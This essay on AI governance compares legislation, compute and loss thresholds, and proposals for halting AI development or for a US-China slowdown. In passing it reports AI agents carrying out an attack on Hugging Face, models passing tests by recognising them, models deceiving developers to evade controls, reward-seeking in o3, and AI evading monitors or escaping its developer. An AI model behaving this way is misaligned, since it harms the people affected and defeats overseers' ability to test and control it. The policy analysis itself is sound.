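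Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares successive versions of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. In early November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 9 November, it said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. On 10 November, it wrote in the prospectus that it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The 9 and 10 November statements are compatible because the policy lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

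Acting on a forecast lets the company prepare before the danger arrives, but outsiders can't check this forecast either. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and METR's redacted material included forecasts for future models.

So far the determination seems to require more work and scrutiny, but not a halt. It triggers Anthropic's plans for logging, security and alignment assessments. Once Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed the threshold, any heavily redacted risk report covering that model must also go to an outside reviewer with no financial interest in the company. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the other implications.

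The promises to delay will be harder to trigger. The leading US companies are so close together that Anthropic will struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. Without that, it would need strong evidence about the safety of every such competitor.

Even a stricter rule would work only if the company noticed the change in time. In its original filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, Zinner reports, it added that this had already happened.

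## Laws that depend on timely and visible evidence of danger

Anthropic can observe its own research directly, yet it warned investors that it might recognise an acceleration only after it had happened. Legislators see the evidence later than the company does and have to agree before they can act on it. Many people in AI policy still rely mainly on legislation, because a law also binds developers who would never adopt a safety policy voluntarily.

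This strategy succeeds only if six conditions hold: evidence of a danger appears, officials understand it, a legislature passes a law, a regulator hires people who can apply it, developers comply, and all of this happens before anyone builds the systems the law is for. If each condition had an independent 80% chance, the chance of all six would be 0.8⁶, or about 26%. But the real chances are linked, because a single shocking accident could make officials understand the danger, speed up a bill and increase the regulator's budget. This is why supporters of legislation think so much about accidents.

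### How long the links take

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024. Duties for developers of general-purpose models began a year later, but the Act let the Commission fine them only from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as recruitment, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards were not ready.

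American states have moved faster with narrower laws. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Its first requirements took effect about a year after the bill was introduced, but it was a second attempt. Governor Gavin Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047 (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since become the third state with such a law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

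AI companies release models on a much shorter schedule. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 5 on 24 July 2026 (Willison, 2026). It released three other versions of Opus in between, so a new one came out about every two months.

| Law | First text | Enacted | Duties on frontier developers begin | Total | Opus versions in that time, at one every two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
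| EU AI Act | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025 | 51 months | about 26 |
| SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months | 6 |
| SB 53, counting from SB 1047 | February 2024 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 23 months | about 11 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months | 11 |

Counting every model version exaggerates the gap because many versions are modest upgrades. Anthropic took 14 months to go from Opus 4 to Opus 5. If that counts as one generation, SB 53 took no more than one generation and the AI Act took nearly four.

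The table also omits the last steps, implementation and compliance. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) treats California's choices about how to implement SB 53 as still open a year after the law passed. Compliance depends partly on the penalties, and SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation, which is too little to change the plans of a company that earns billions. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of these developers' worldwide turnover.

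### Too early and too late

The AI Act shows what can go wrong when legislators start early. The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by use, with strict rules for areas such as hiring and credit, but had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and negotiators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models, which are now the most important kind of AI system.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic didn't ask for stronger laws sooner. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected AI to become dangerous but couldn't tell what form the danger would take or how to test for it. It had learned from its own voluntary policy that a fixed list of requirements can put 95% of the compliance effort into things that hardly matter and miss some of the largest risks altogether. A company can rewrite its policy in a few months, but a legislature can't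 easily change a statute that fast. So Anthropic supported transparency laws first, hoping that the information they revealed would help legislators write precise rules later.

The drawback is that governments have to pass two laws, one to collect evidence of danger and another to act on it. By June 2026, Amodei thought the dangers were clear enough to justify binding rules, and he worried that governments' first steps were at least a year behind the technology.

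Waiting for evidence is also risky because people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it has become hard to control, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Once customers have built products on a model and investors have paid for the data centres, many more people oppose a rule that blocks it. Some consequences can't be undone at all. For example, a government can stop a company from selling a model but can't retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

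Legislators can ease the dilemma by letting officials update the details. The European Commission can change the AI Act's technical thresholds without new legislation. Under SB 53, a state department reviews the law's definitions every year and recommends changes, but these take effect only if the legislature passes them. The European method is quicker, but it requires legislators to trust an agency with more power.

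### Waiting for an accident

Politicians can pass laws quickly after a disaster. The US Congress passed the Patriot Act within seven weeks of the attacks of September 2001, drawing heavily on proposals that officials had already drafted. An AI accident might have a similar effect, but only if people could see that AI had caused it and it happened early enough to leave time to pass a law.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 came closer than any earlier event to providing timely and visible evidence of danger, and it changed what the companies asked for. OpenAI had opposed SB 53. After its agents carried out the attack, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September it asked Congress for mandatory national rules, including tests that a model would have to pass before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI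 asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). The leading companies also agreed, under a White House accord on superintelligence, to set standards and best practices for safety.

The American public was already uneasy about AI. In an AP-NORC poll published in October, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and 8% thought too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

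None of this had produced a binding federal law by early December. Polls like these measure worry, and a worried voter may still care more about prices or immigration. Most of the companies in the accord wanted one, so it does least about the developers that other companies worry about.

California's existing law, SB 53, did not cover the attack, Pho reports. Hundreds of agents had broken into another company, but nobody was hurt. Most of the incidents that developers must report involve death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must also report models that deceive them to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both California bills, says it was a mistake that the law did not cover the attack. An accident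 can therefore alarm the company responsible and still be too mild for a law that legislators wrote with a catastrophe in mind.

The time it takes to legislate is an even greater problem. If legislators had begun work on the day of the attack and moved as fast as California did with SB 53, new duties would start in July 2027. At the speed of the RAISE Act they would start in May 2028, and at the speed of the AI Act in late 2030. The AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A much worse accident might shorten the process to weeks, but nobody can count on an accident being bad enough to do that while leaving the world able to respond.

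Accidents also draw attention to whatever has just gone wrong. A summer of break-ins builds support for rules about hacking, but much less for rules about models that behave well because they can recognise a test, since passing a test this way produces no incident.

### Training compute as a trigger

A law that acts before any accident needs some other sign of danger that officials can check. Most existing laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers know the figure roughly in advance, and it is hard to dispute. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. SB 53 and the RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶.

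These thresholds assume that dangerous models need more compute than harmless ones. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reported in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum discussion of the disclosure, that figure includes the training that follows pretraining. SB 53 counts that later training too, so a fuller count would not bring these models above the threshold.

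Most of the year's Claude models therefore fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, and will fall outside New York's. Anthropic is still covered, because a developer that has trained even one model above the threshold must publish a safety framework. One commenter in the same discussion thinks the figure is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models having used more than 10²⁶. But a developer whose strongest models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under either law. Europe's threshold is ten times lower and probably covers more of the models, though Anthropic says some used considerably less than 10²⁶ without saying how much less. The European Commission can also designate a model below its threshold.

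A fixed compute threshold becomes less effective every year as algorithms improve. Anthropic's policy gives an example of a normal year in which algorithms become three times as efficient. At that rate, the compute required to match a given model would fall by a factor of about 7.5 (3^(22/12)) over the 22 months that New York needed. If a legislature set the threshold to catch the most dangerous models of the day, equally capable models could fall below it by the time the law took effect.

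One remedy is to limit the compute a company spends on improving its models' abilities, instead of the size of any single training run. Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose this in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, and they would rather classify some harmless work as capabilities research than let companies relabel capabilities research as something else. Companies could not escape such a limit by training more efficiently, but inspectors would have to see how a company divides up all its computers.

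### OpenAI's proposal to measure loss

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should compare their models by another measure, pretraining loss. He published OpenAI's own figures as a first step.

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text, one token at a time, a token being a word or piece of a word. To measure the loss, researchers give the model text that it has not seen before and record the probability *p* that it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a text of *N* tokens:

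loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) ÷ *N*

perplexity = e^loss

A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of about 2.5, meaning the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.70 gives a perplexity of about 2. Unlike a compute threshold, loss reflects better algorithms and data as well as bigger computers. Developers can also measure it before they use the model for any work.

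Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear when loss reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He also expects the usual ways of auditing alignment to keep getting weaker. He wants developers to agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. They would cross each limit only after reaching a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as developing a successor to reading models' written reasoning.

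Published figures suggest there is little time to agree on anything. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that OpenAI's pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since been falling by 0.156 a year. A developer would have taken 11 months to cross Pachocki's window at the old rate and would take less than seven weeks at the new one. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden acceleration is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts this but notes that OpenAI had only a small amount of test text.

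Kaplan welcomes the data but sees drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures behind this objection, with abilities scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
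| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was 12 points more capable. Kaplan concludes that a model's loss gives a rough lower bound on what it will be able to do, but no upper bound.

A limit could also change how developers build models. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that companies would try to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. That would be bad for safety, because Apollo Research and OpenAI found that reward-seeking grew during this kind of training in o3. Companies could also use the wait to find better training methods. That would create an overhang, a stock of unused advances that allows a sudden jump in capabilities once the limit is lifted.

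Comparing companies by loss is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with the negative logarithms adding up to 1,000 for each. One splits the passage into 1,250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token. The other splits it into 1,600 tokens and has a loss of 0.625, so it seems to have passed a limit of 0.70 that the first has not reached.

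Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set. They worry more about cheating. A very capable model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, because it would assign zero probability to every word containing that letter. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones unless they could read the training code and data. Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit, since an incomplete slowdown gains some time and the rules could be extended later. They also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough to become superhuman AI researchers through later training alone, in which case a limit on loss would come too late to prevent the development they most want to slow.

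Instead of a single limit on loss, Kaplan proposes three measures: a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside the companies would check the results. These measures are much more closely tied to the danger, but they are harder to determine. Even after weeks inside Anthropic, METR could only estimate the third within a wide range. Compute and loss are weaker guides to danger, but a regulator could set a numerical limit on them in advance.

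### What officials would have to show

Current American proposals differ most in how much evidence the government would need before it could stop a model. SB 53 and the RAISE Act give it no such power.

In his June essay, Amodei compares frontier AI to aircraft and proposes that models above a compute threshold go to a qualified outside tester, either a public agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. The tester would assess the risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block deployment if it judged the risk unacceptable in light of the assessment. Amodei suggests no number for the threshold, but if Congress copied California's, most of Anthropic's own models from 2026 would need no test.

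On 16 October, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. This bill would require less. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that evaluators would need no licence and that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and would change. Amodei's November outline restored the licence requirement for testers and extended the government's power to block a model to cover a company's internal use of it.

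| Proposal | What brings a model under review | What has to happen before the government can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's June essay | Training compute above a threshold | An outside assessment, and a judgement that the risk is unacceptable in one of four areas |
| The leaked Anthropic bill | An evaluation by testers who need no licence | The government persuades a court that a catastrophic risk is imminent |
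| OpenAI's September request | The model's capabilities | The model fails to clear an evaluation before deployment |
| Amodei's November outline | The start of frontier training or internal use | Abilities pass a threshold without matching gains in safety and security |

Each proposal's effect depends on whether a model may go ahead when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's biology tests have already given ambiguous results. The leaked bill would let a model with such results go ahead, because officials could not prove that a catastrophe was imminent, while a strict evaluation gate would make it wait until the developer had better evidence. The break-ins of 2026 probably would not have met the bill's standard either, since they did little lasting damage. Under the bill, a government might have all the relevant facts and still be unable to use its power until a catastrophe was nearly certain.

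Requiring proof of imminent catastrophe before officials can hold back a model does protect companies from officials who want to punish a rival or a critic, and Amodei also asks for safeguards against political favouritism in his June essay. But legislators could instead address that concern by limiting how long officials may hold a model back before they must justify the decision to a court.

### If progress is sudden, hidden or unwelcome to politicians

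If progress is sudden, any plan that needs new legislation after the danger appears would fail, but powers that officials already hold would remain largely useful. The AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict or recall a general-purpose model, so Europe could in principle act within weeks. However, the order would apply only to the European market, so the model would still be running on its developer's computers elsewhere.

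Progress inside companies is a more immediate problem. Anthropic's chart of its own models includes three unreleased ones, from August, September and November 2026. The November model is well ahead of Fable 5.2, its best public one, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The AI Act largely exempts research and testing done before a model reaches the market. SB 53 does better, because it requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These are normally due every three months, but Anthropic produced all three models in about that time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, so officials without access to the companies will rely on whatever the companies choose to measure.

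Existing laws might not survive a hostile political climate either. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and a federal statute could replace them with something weaker. Incident reports, whistleblower protections and published safety frameworks would still be useful in the states that kept them, but all they do is inform people who have the power to act. A bill drafted in advance would also still be useful if the political mood changed after an accident, provided its drafters had kept the thresholds up to date.

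## Stopping AI development worldwide

A national law does not bind developers in other countries. People who think nobody will learn to align advanced AI in time therefore want a halt, meaning an indefinite, enforced stop to developing more capable AI anywhere. The most detailed plans for a halt come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that did technical alignment research before turning to policy in 2023.

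Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, accept that governments are not yet willing to halt AI development. For now, they ask for an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects anywhere if they decided to. Malo Bourgon of MIRI asked Canadian MPs for the same thing and conceded that there is not yet the political will for an agreement to stop (transcript on openparliament.ca).

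### Four trajectories

Barnett and Scher compare four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and rate the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each. One kind is "bad lock-in", in which harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable worldwide dictatorship.

| Trajectory | What happens | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Countries build the means to stop AI development together, then use them | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
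| US national project | The US government races to superintelligence and tries to control AI everywhere | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | Governments mostly leave decisions to the companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Rival states keep each other's AI weak by threatening to attack it | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

A national project would have to keep its lead, prevent theft and avoid a war with China while racing to build something that nobody yet knows how to control. MIRI's *Summary*, from April 2026, adds that even winning the race would not help, because the AI, not the United States, would end up with the power.

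The light-touch approach, roughly the American one when MIRI wrote the summary, leaves companies racing each other with security too weak to keep out foreign spies. It probably also leads to the open release of very capable models. Such models might help people make biological weapons, and Barnett and Scher doubt that defences could keep up with those weapons.

Threats of sabotage could slow AI without much cooperation, but only if each country could see its rivals' projects and disrupt them before they became dangerous. AI companies would need security that kept out terrorists but not rival states. Even if countries stopped competing for military advantage, they might still build dangerous systems for economic reasons.

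The ratings favour the halt partly because they assume it works. Governments that tried to arrange a halt and failed would be back in one of the situations covered by the other three rows. The off switch is less vulnerable to that failure than the halt itself, since governments that never agreed to a halt could still use it against a terrorist group or an AI system that had escaped its developer.

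### How governments would enforce a halt

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition and run its executive council. They would not have to trust each other, because each could independently check the other's compliance.

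The coalition would start by finding the world's AI chips. Police and intelligence agencies would examine sales records and electricity use, inspect suspicious sites and encourage whistleblowers. New chips are easier to track because very few companies can make them. Voluntary declarations would not be enough, since each side would assume the other was hiding chips.

Owners would then have to move large groups of chips into monitored facilities. Outside these facilities, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, worth about $500,000 in total in 2025. Inspectors would check whether the chips in a facility were running existing models, which the treaty allows, or training new ones. At first they would need physical access, but tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

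The treaty bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. These limits are strict enough that nobody could legally retrain DeepSeek-R1, an open Chinese model from early 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

The limit on unmonitored chips makes the ban on large runs hard to evade. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Sixteen of them running all year at 40% of that speed would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations, so they would take five years to reach the banned scale.

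Governments would also prohibit research that makes general AI more capable or makes violations harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, few enough that governments could monitor them through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Developers would have to use approved methods for medium-sized training runs.

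Any country outside the treaty could keep developing AI and would soon take the lead. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up within about six months if the United States stopped alone. If only the United States and China stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The treaty's members would first use export controls, diplomacy and sanctions against countries outside it, and could then disrupt a project by "other means". These presumably include sabotage and military force, so the halt would still carry some of the risk of war that leads MIRI to reject the threat of sabotage.

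### What has to be true

A halt does most of its good if alignment is too hard to solve in the time available, dangerous AI still needs large computing facilities that inspectors can find, the major powers come to fear the same thing, and the halt lasts long enough for people to use the time.

MIRI's case for the first condition relies heavily on doubts that AI can safely do alignment research. The failures of 2026 give those doubts some support but cannot show that alignment would take decades.

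The second condition is the most fragile. According to a 2024 estimate that Scher and colleagues use, better algorithms cut the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If research continued at that pace during a halt, today's most capable models would gradually come within reach of small facilities. Kaplan's disclosure that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations gives a rough starting point:

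Time until a run of 10²⁴ operations matches one of 10²⁶ today: ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years

Time until 16 H100s can match it in a year's work: ln 500 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 5.7 years

After that, a developer could match such a model while owning too few chips to be monitored. If help from AI has doubled the pace of algorithmic progress, both times fall by half. A single discovery could also shorten them without warning. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the required computing by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress.

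These figures assume that nobody restricts research. A halt would slow progress, because researchers test new algorithms on large computers, but nobody knows by how much. If the annual rate of improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale, fell by 90%, the 4.2 years would become 42.

Ordinary computers are a smaller worry for now. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* cites an estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, far too many to link up in secret. But three more years of unrestricted research at the old pace would reduce the share to between 0.2 and 0.4%.

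Existing models are a more urgent problem. Scher and colleagues designed their treaty to control training, and they warn that it must take effect before anyone trains an AI that can substantially automate AI research. After that, inspectors would also have to control what people do with finished models, which is much more intrusive. Anthropic has already said that its own threshold for automated research has been met, so a halt that began in 2027 would probably need stronger controls than those MIRI drafted in 2025.

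Frontier AI development still requires large facilities, so the condition holds today. But it weakens each year that governments wait, and to keep it true during a halt, they must control research as well as chips.

### Restricting research itself

The AI Futures Project started a public argument about such controls in July 2026, when it published *AI 2040: Plan A*. The scenario recommends that the United States and China negotiate a slowdown and make developers publish their algorithms. One commenter instead wanted governments to restrict the teaching and publication of advanced machine learning, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons, and to let only researchers with a security clearance see new results.

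One of the scenario's authors objected that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to assess the dangers of AI and companies' safety claims, but was open to such limits if there were political will and a way to reduce this harm. The commenter replied that the public needs to assess those claims mainly if companies keep building new models, which the commenter wanted to ban. Open discussion is much more valuable under a slowdown than under a complete halt, though the public would still need it to decide when to end a halt.

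Another participant raised the problem of secret state projects. If researchers discovered how to build superintelligence with few chips, and the US and Chinese governments kept the method to themselves, either government could use it without the other knowing. The agreement would survive only if each feared superintelligence enough to refrain even if the other might not. That takes much more fear than accepting a halt that both sides can verify. The commenter who wanted secrecy conceded that extinction would still be about 95% likely within three years of such a discovery, and defended secrecy as a way to delay it.

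Another participant doubted that regulators could do more than halve the pace of algorithmic progress, because a small agency would have to judge every new technique while companies and other governments argued with it. They preferred destroying most of the chips, the factories that make them and the machines that equip those factories. Rebuilding the industry and training frontier models again would then take 10 to 20 years, which would give governments time to revive a broken agreement. Scher and colleagues had considered something similar but chose to leave the chips in place so people could keep using existing AI.

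A member of the AI Futures Project thought that destroying the chip supply chain might be as good as Plan A, but worried that a secret project with 100,000 chips could gain a decisive advantage in a world with few other chips. The reply was that most of the chips would wear out in about five years, and that powers frightened enough to destroy their own factories would bomb anyone they caught running such a project. The threat of bombing would deter a small country more than it would deter the United States or China.

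### Plan S

The scenario includes a complete shutdown, called Plan S, as an alternative. One author described Plan S in the same discussion as a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

*AI 2040 Plan A* does not recommend Plan S, a worldwide stop to AI development, mainly because it expects the agreement to fail. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes its view that Plan S could well break down "within a decade or so", even if governments carried it out competently, and that countries would then start racing again. It cites the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons but fell apart after thirty years. *AI 2040 Plan A* would rather use a limited period of cooperation to carefully build somewhat more capable AI and have it help with alignment. Its preferred versions of Plan S also assume the agreement will end, so the world would stop for several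 years, make a plan and then resume.

Barnett and Scher think the necessary research could take decades. If they are right, and the AI Futures Project is right about treaties, a halt would end before alignment was solved. The halt could still be worthwhile if researchers used the years well, but it would not achieve what MIRI wants from it.

Nate Soares of MIRI thinks Plan S is the better course. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Mowshowitz quotes his argument that people who work on alignment with the help of AI will probably converge on wrong answers. Soares thinks the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people who have already come that far are unlikely to listen. Soares still calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen. It could produce evidence that persuades world leaders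 to switch to Plan S.

The choice depends on whether AI can help with alignment before it becomes dangerous, and on how long treaties last. The errors AI assistants made in the Hugging Face investigation give some support to Soares's argument. But the investigators eventually noticed those errors, and his argument holds only if the important ones stay hidden.

### Too early in 2023, or too late now

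In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but the leading laboratories did not pause. Amodei still thinks slowing down at that time "made little sense" because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment.

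The case for waiting is a reasonable objection to a six-month pause for studying models, but a weaker one to a halt, whose supporters also want time to find chips and set up inspections. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for the right moment risks missing it. The longer governments wait, the more chips they have to find and the more likely that some state has built a secret facility.

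A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion thinks the best moment to stop AI development has already passed, and that OpenAI's o-series of reasoning models may have been the point of no return for keeping AI under control.

Amodei now considers the models good enough to learn from but still rejects a pause, so timing is not his only objection. A statement from late 2025, which Scher and colleagues say tens of thousands of people signed, sets no dates. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it.

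### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put a version of this idea before the US Congress in September 2026. Their bill would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had rules and a review process. Under *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

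The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Some of today's models arguably qualify. The new department would supervise the destruction of such systems, whereas MIRI's treaty would let people keep using existing AI. The bill also commits the United States to seek international agreements, but no American law can guarantee them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the pause would gain only about six months if other countries did not join.

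Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill. But Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress and that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The bill has not become law, but Gioino (2026), in *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*, reports that Sanders will try again in January, when he will have a Senate majority behind him. Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

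Public opinion is moving in Sanders's direction. In November, voters approved 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, according to *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban* (Giella, 2026). In a Politico poll, about two in three Americans saw at least a moderate risk of advanced AI destroying humanity. A commenter in the forum discussion *What's the plan for Plan A legislation* thinks this momentum favours Plan S over Plan A. But people can vote against a data centre because of noise or electricity prices without wanting a worldwide ban, and American votes are not evidence that China's leaders share the fear.

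### The price of an unnecessary halt

If alignment is easy, a halt delays the benefits of advanced AI and prevents little harm. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would give up useful AI, end the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create powers that an authoritarian government could abuse. They would still allow specialised AI for purposes such as medicine, which would preserve some of the benefits.

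An invented example gives a sense of scale. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that advanced AI would have prevented a quarter of those deaths, and that a halt delays it by 20 years:

Deaths the halt fails to prevent: 20 × 15 million = 300 million

Expected deaths avoided per percentage point of extinction risk removed: 1% × 8 billion = 80 million

Among people alive today, the halt would prevent more deaths than it causes if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least about 4 percentage points. Eliminating the 10% risk that Scher and colleagues say many experts accept would avoid 800 million expected deaths. If alignment is easy and the risk is only 1%, the halt would cause nearly four times as many deaths as it prevents. The case for the halt is much stronger if future generations also count, because extinction would prevent them all from living.

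A needless halt might also last a long time. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that governments would tend to extend a temporary moratorium, as Germany did with its suspension of nuclear plants in 2011, because nobody can strictly prove that a new AI system is safe. People who feared for their jobs might defend the ban too. MIRI's treaty could end after alignment researchers had built a record of success over several years, but they would have to do so without training more capable models to test their methods on.

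## A negotiated slowdown between the United States and China

A negotiated slowdown would let researchers keep training more capable models, but only at a pace both governments could verify. The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

Plan A is a year-by-year story, but AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls it a recommendation and not a prediction. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the American government makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would. According to 80,000 Hours' interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the authors give something like Plan A a 5 to 20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts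 the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does happen.

In the scenario, the governments slow down the research that would let AI rapidly build better AI. The economy still roughly doubles every year, and by 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs. Axios' *First look* (2026) summed up the advice as slowing everything down, which is easy to misread.

### How the deal would work

1. In 2029, the two governments stop new training runs for about six months while they set up inspections.

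2. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and locate the existing ones. Most of these are in giant data centres that are hard to hide, and sales records help to trace the rest. The authors expect the governments to find about 98.5%.

3. Owners move the chips into licensed data centres that the other country can audit.

4. Training resumes under a limit on capabilities, which both countries raise together. Companies publish nearly all their research, so each government can see what the other's companies are doing and object.

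5. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at AI that is about as good as the top human experts. Huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment.

6. Around 2040, once people are confident that the AIs are aligned, development continues to superintelligence.

Until the pause, most progress comes from adding chips. Regulators hold back new algorithms because nobody can uninvent one, and a secret project can copy an algorithm much more easily than it can acquire a data centre.

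*AI 2040 transparency plan* would let anyone ask to see a company's code, experiments or records of its models' reasoning. The model weights would stay inside the data centre, which could send out only about one megabyte of data a second. At that rate, a 10-terabyte model would take nearly four months to copy out, in public view. A model would have to be larger than about 600 terabytes for stealing it this way to take decades, as Astral Codex Ten says it would.

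The authors estimate that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak to secret projects under this system. That would fall to about 47% if auditors published only redacted reports, and to about 14% if researchers could not leave the site. The authors accept the higher leakage because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects. With open records, academics and rival companies can check a developer's safety claims, so officials don't have to rely on the developer's own staff. Openness also gives companies less reason to race, since they would have to share any discovery immediately.

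### The threat to destroy each other's chips

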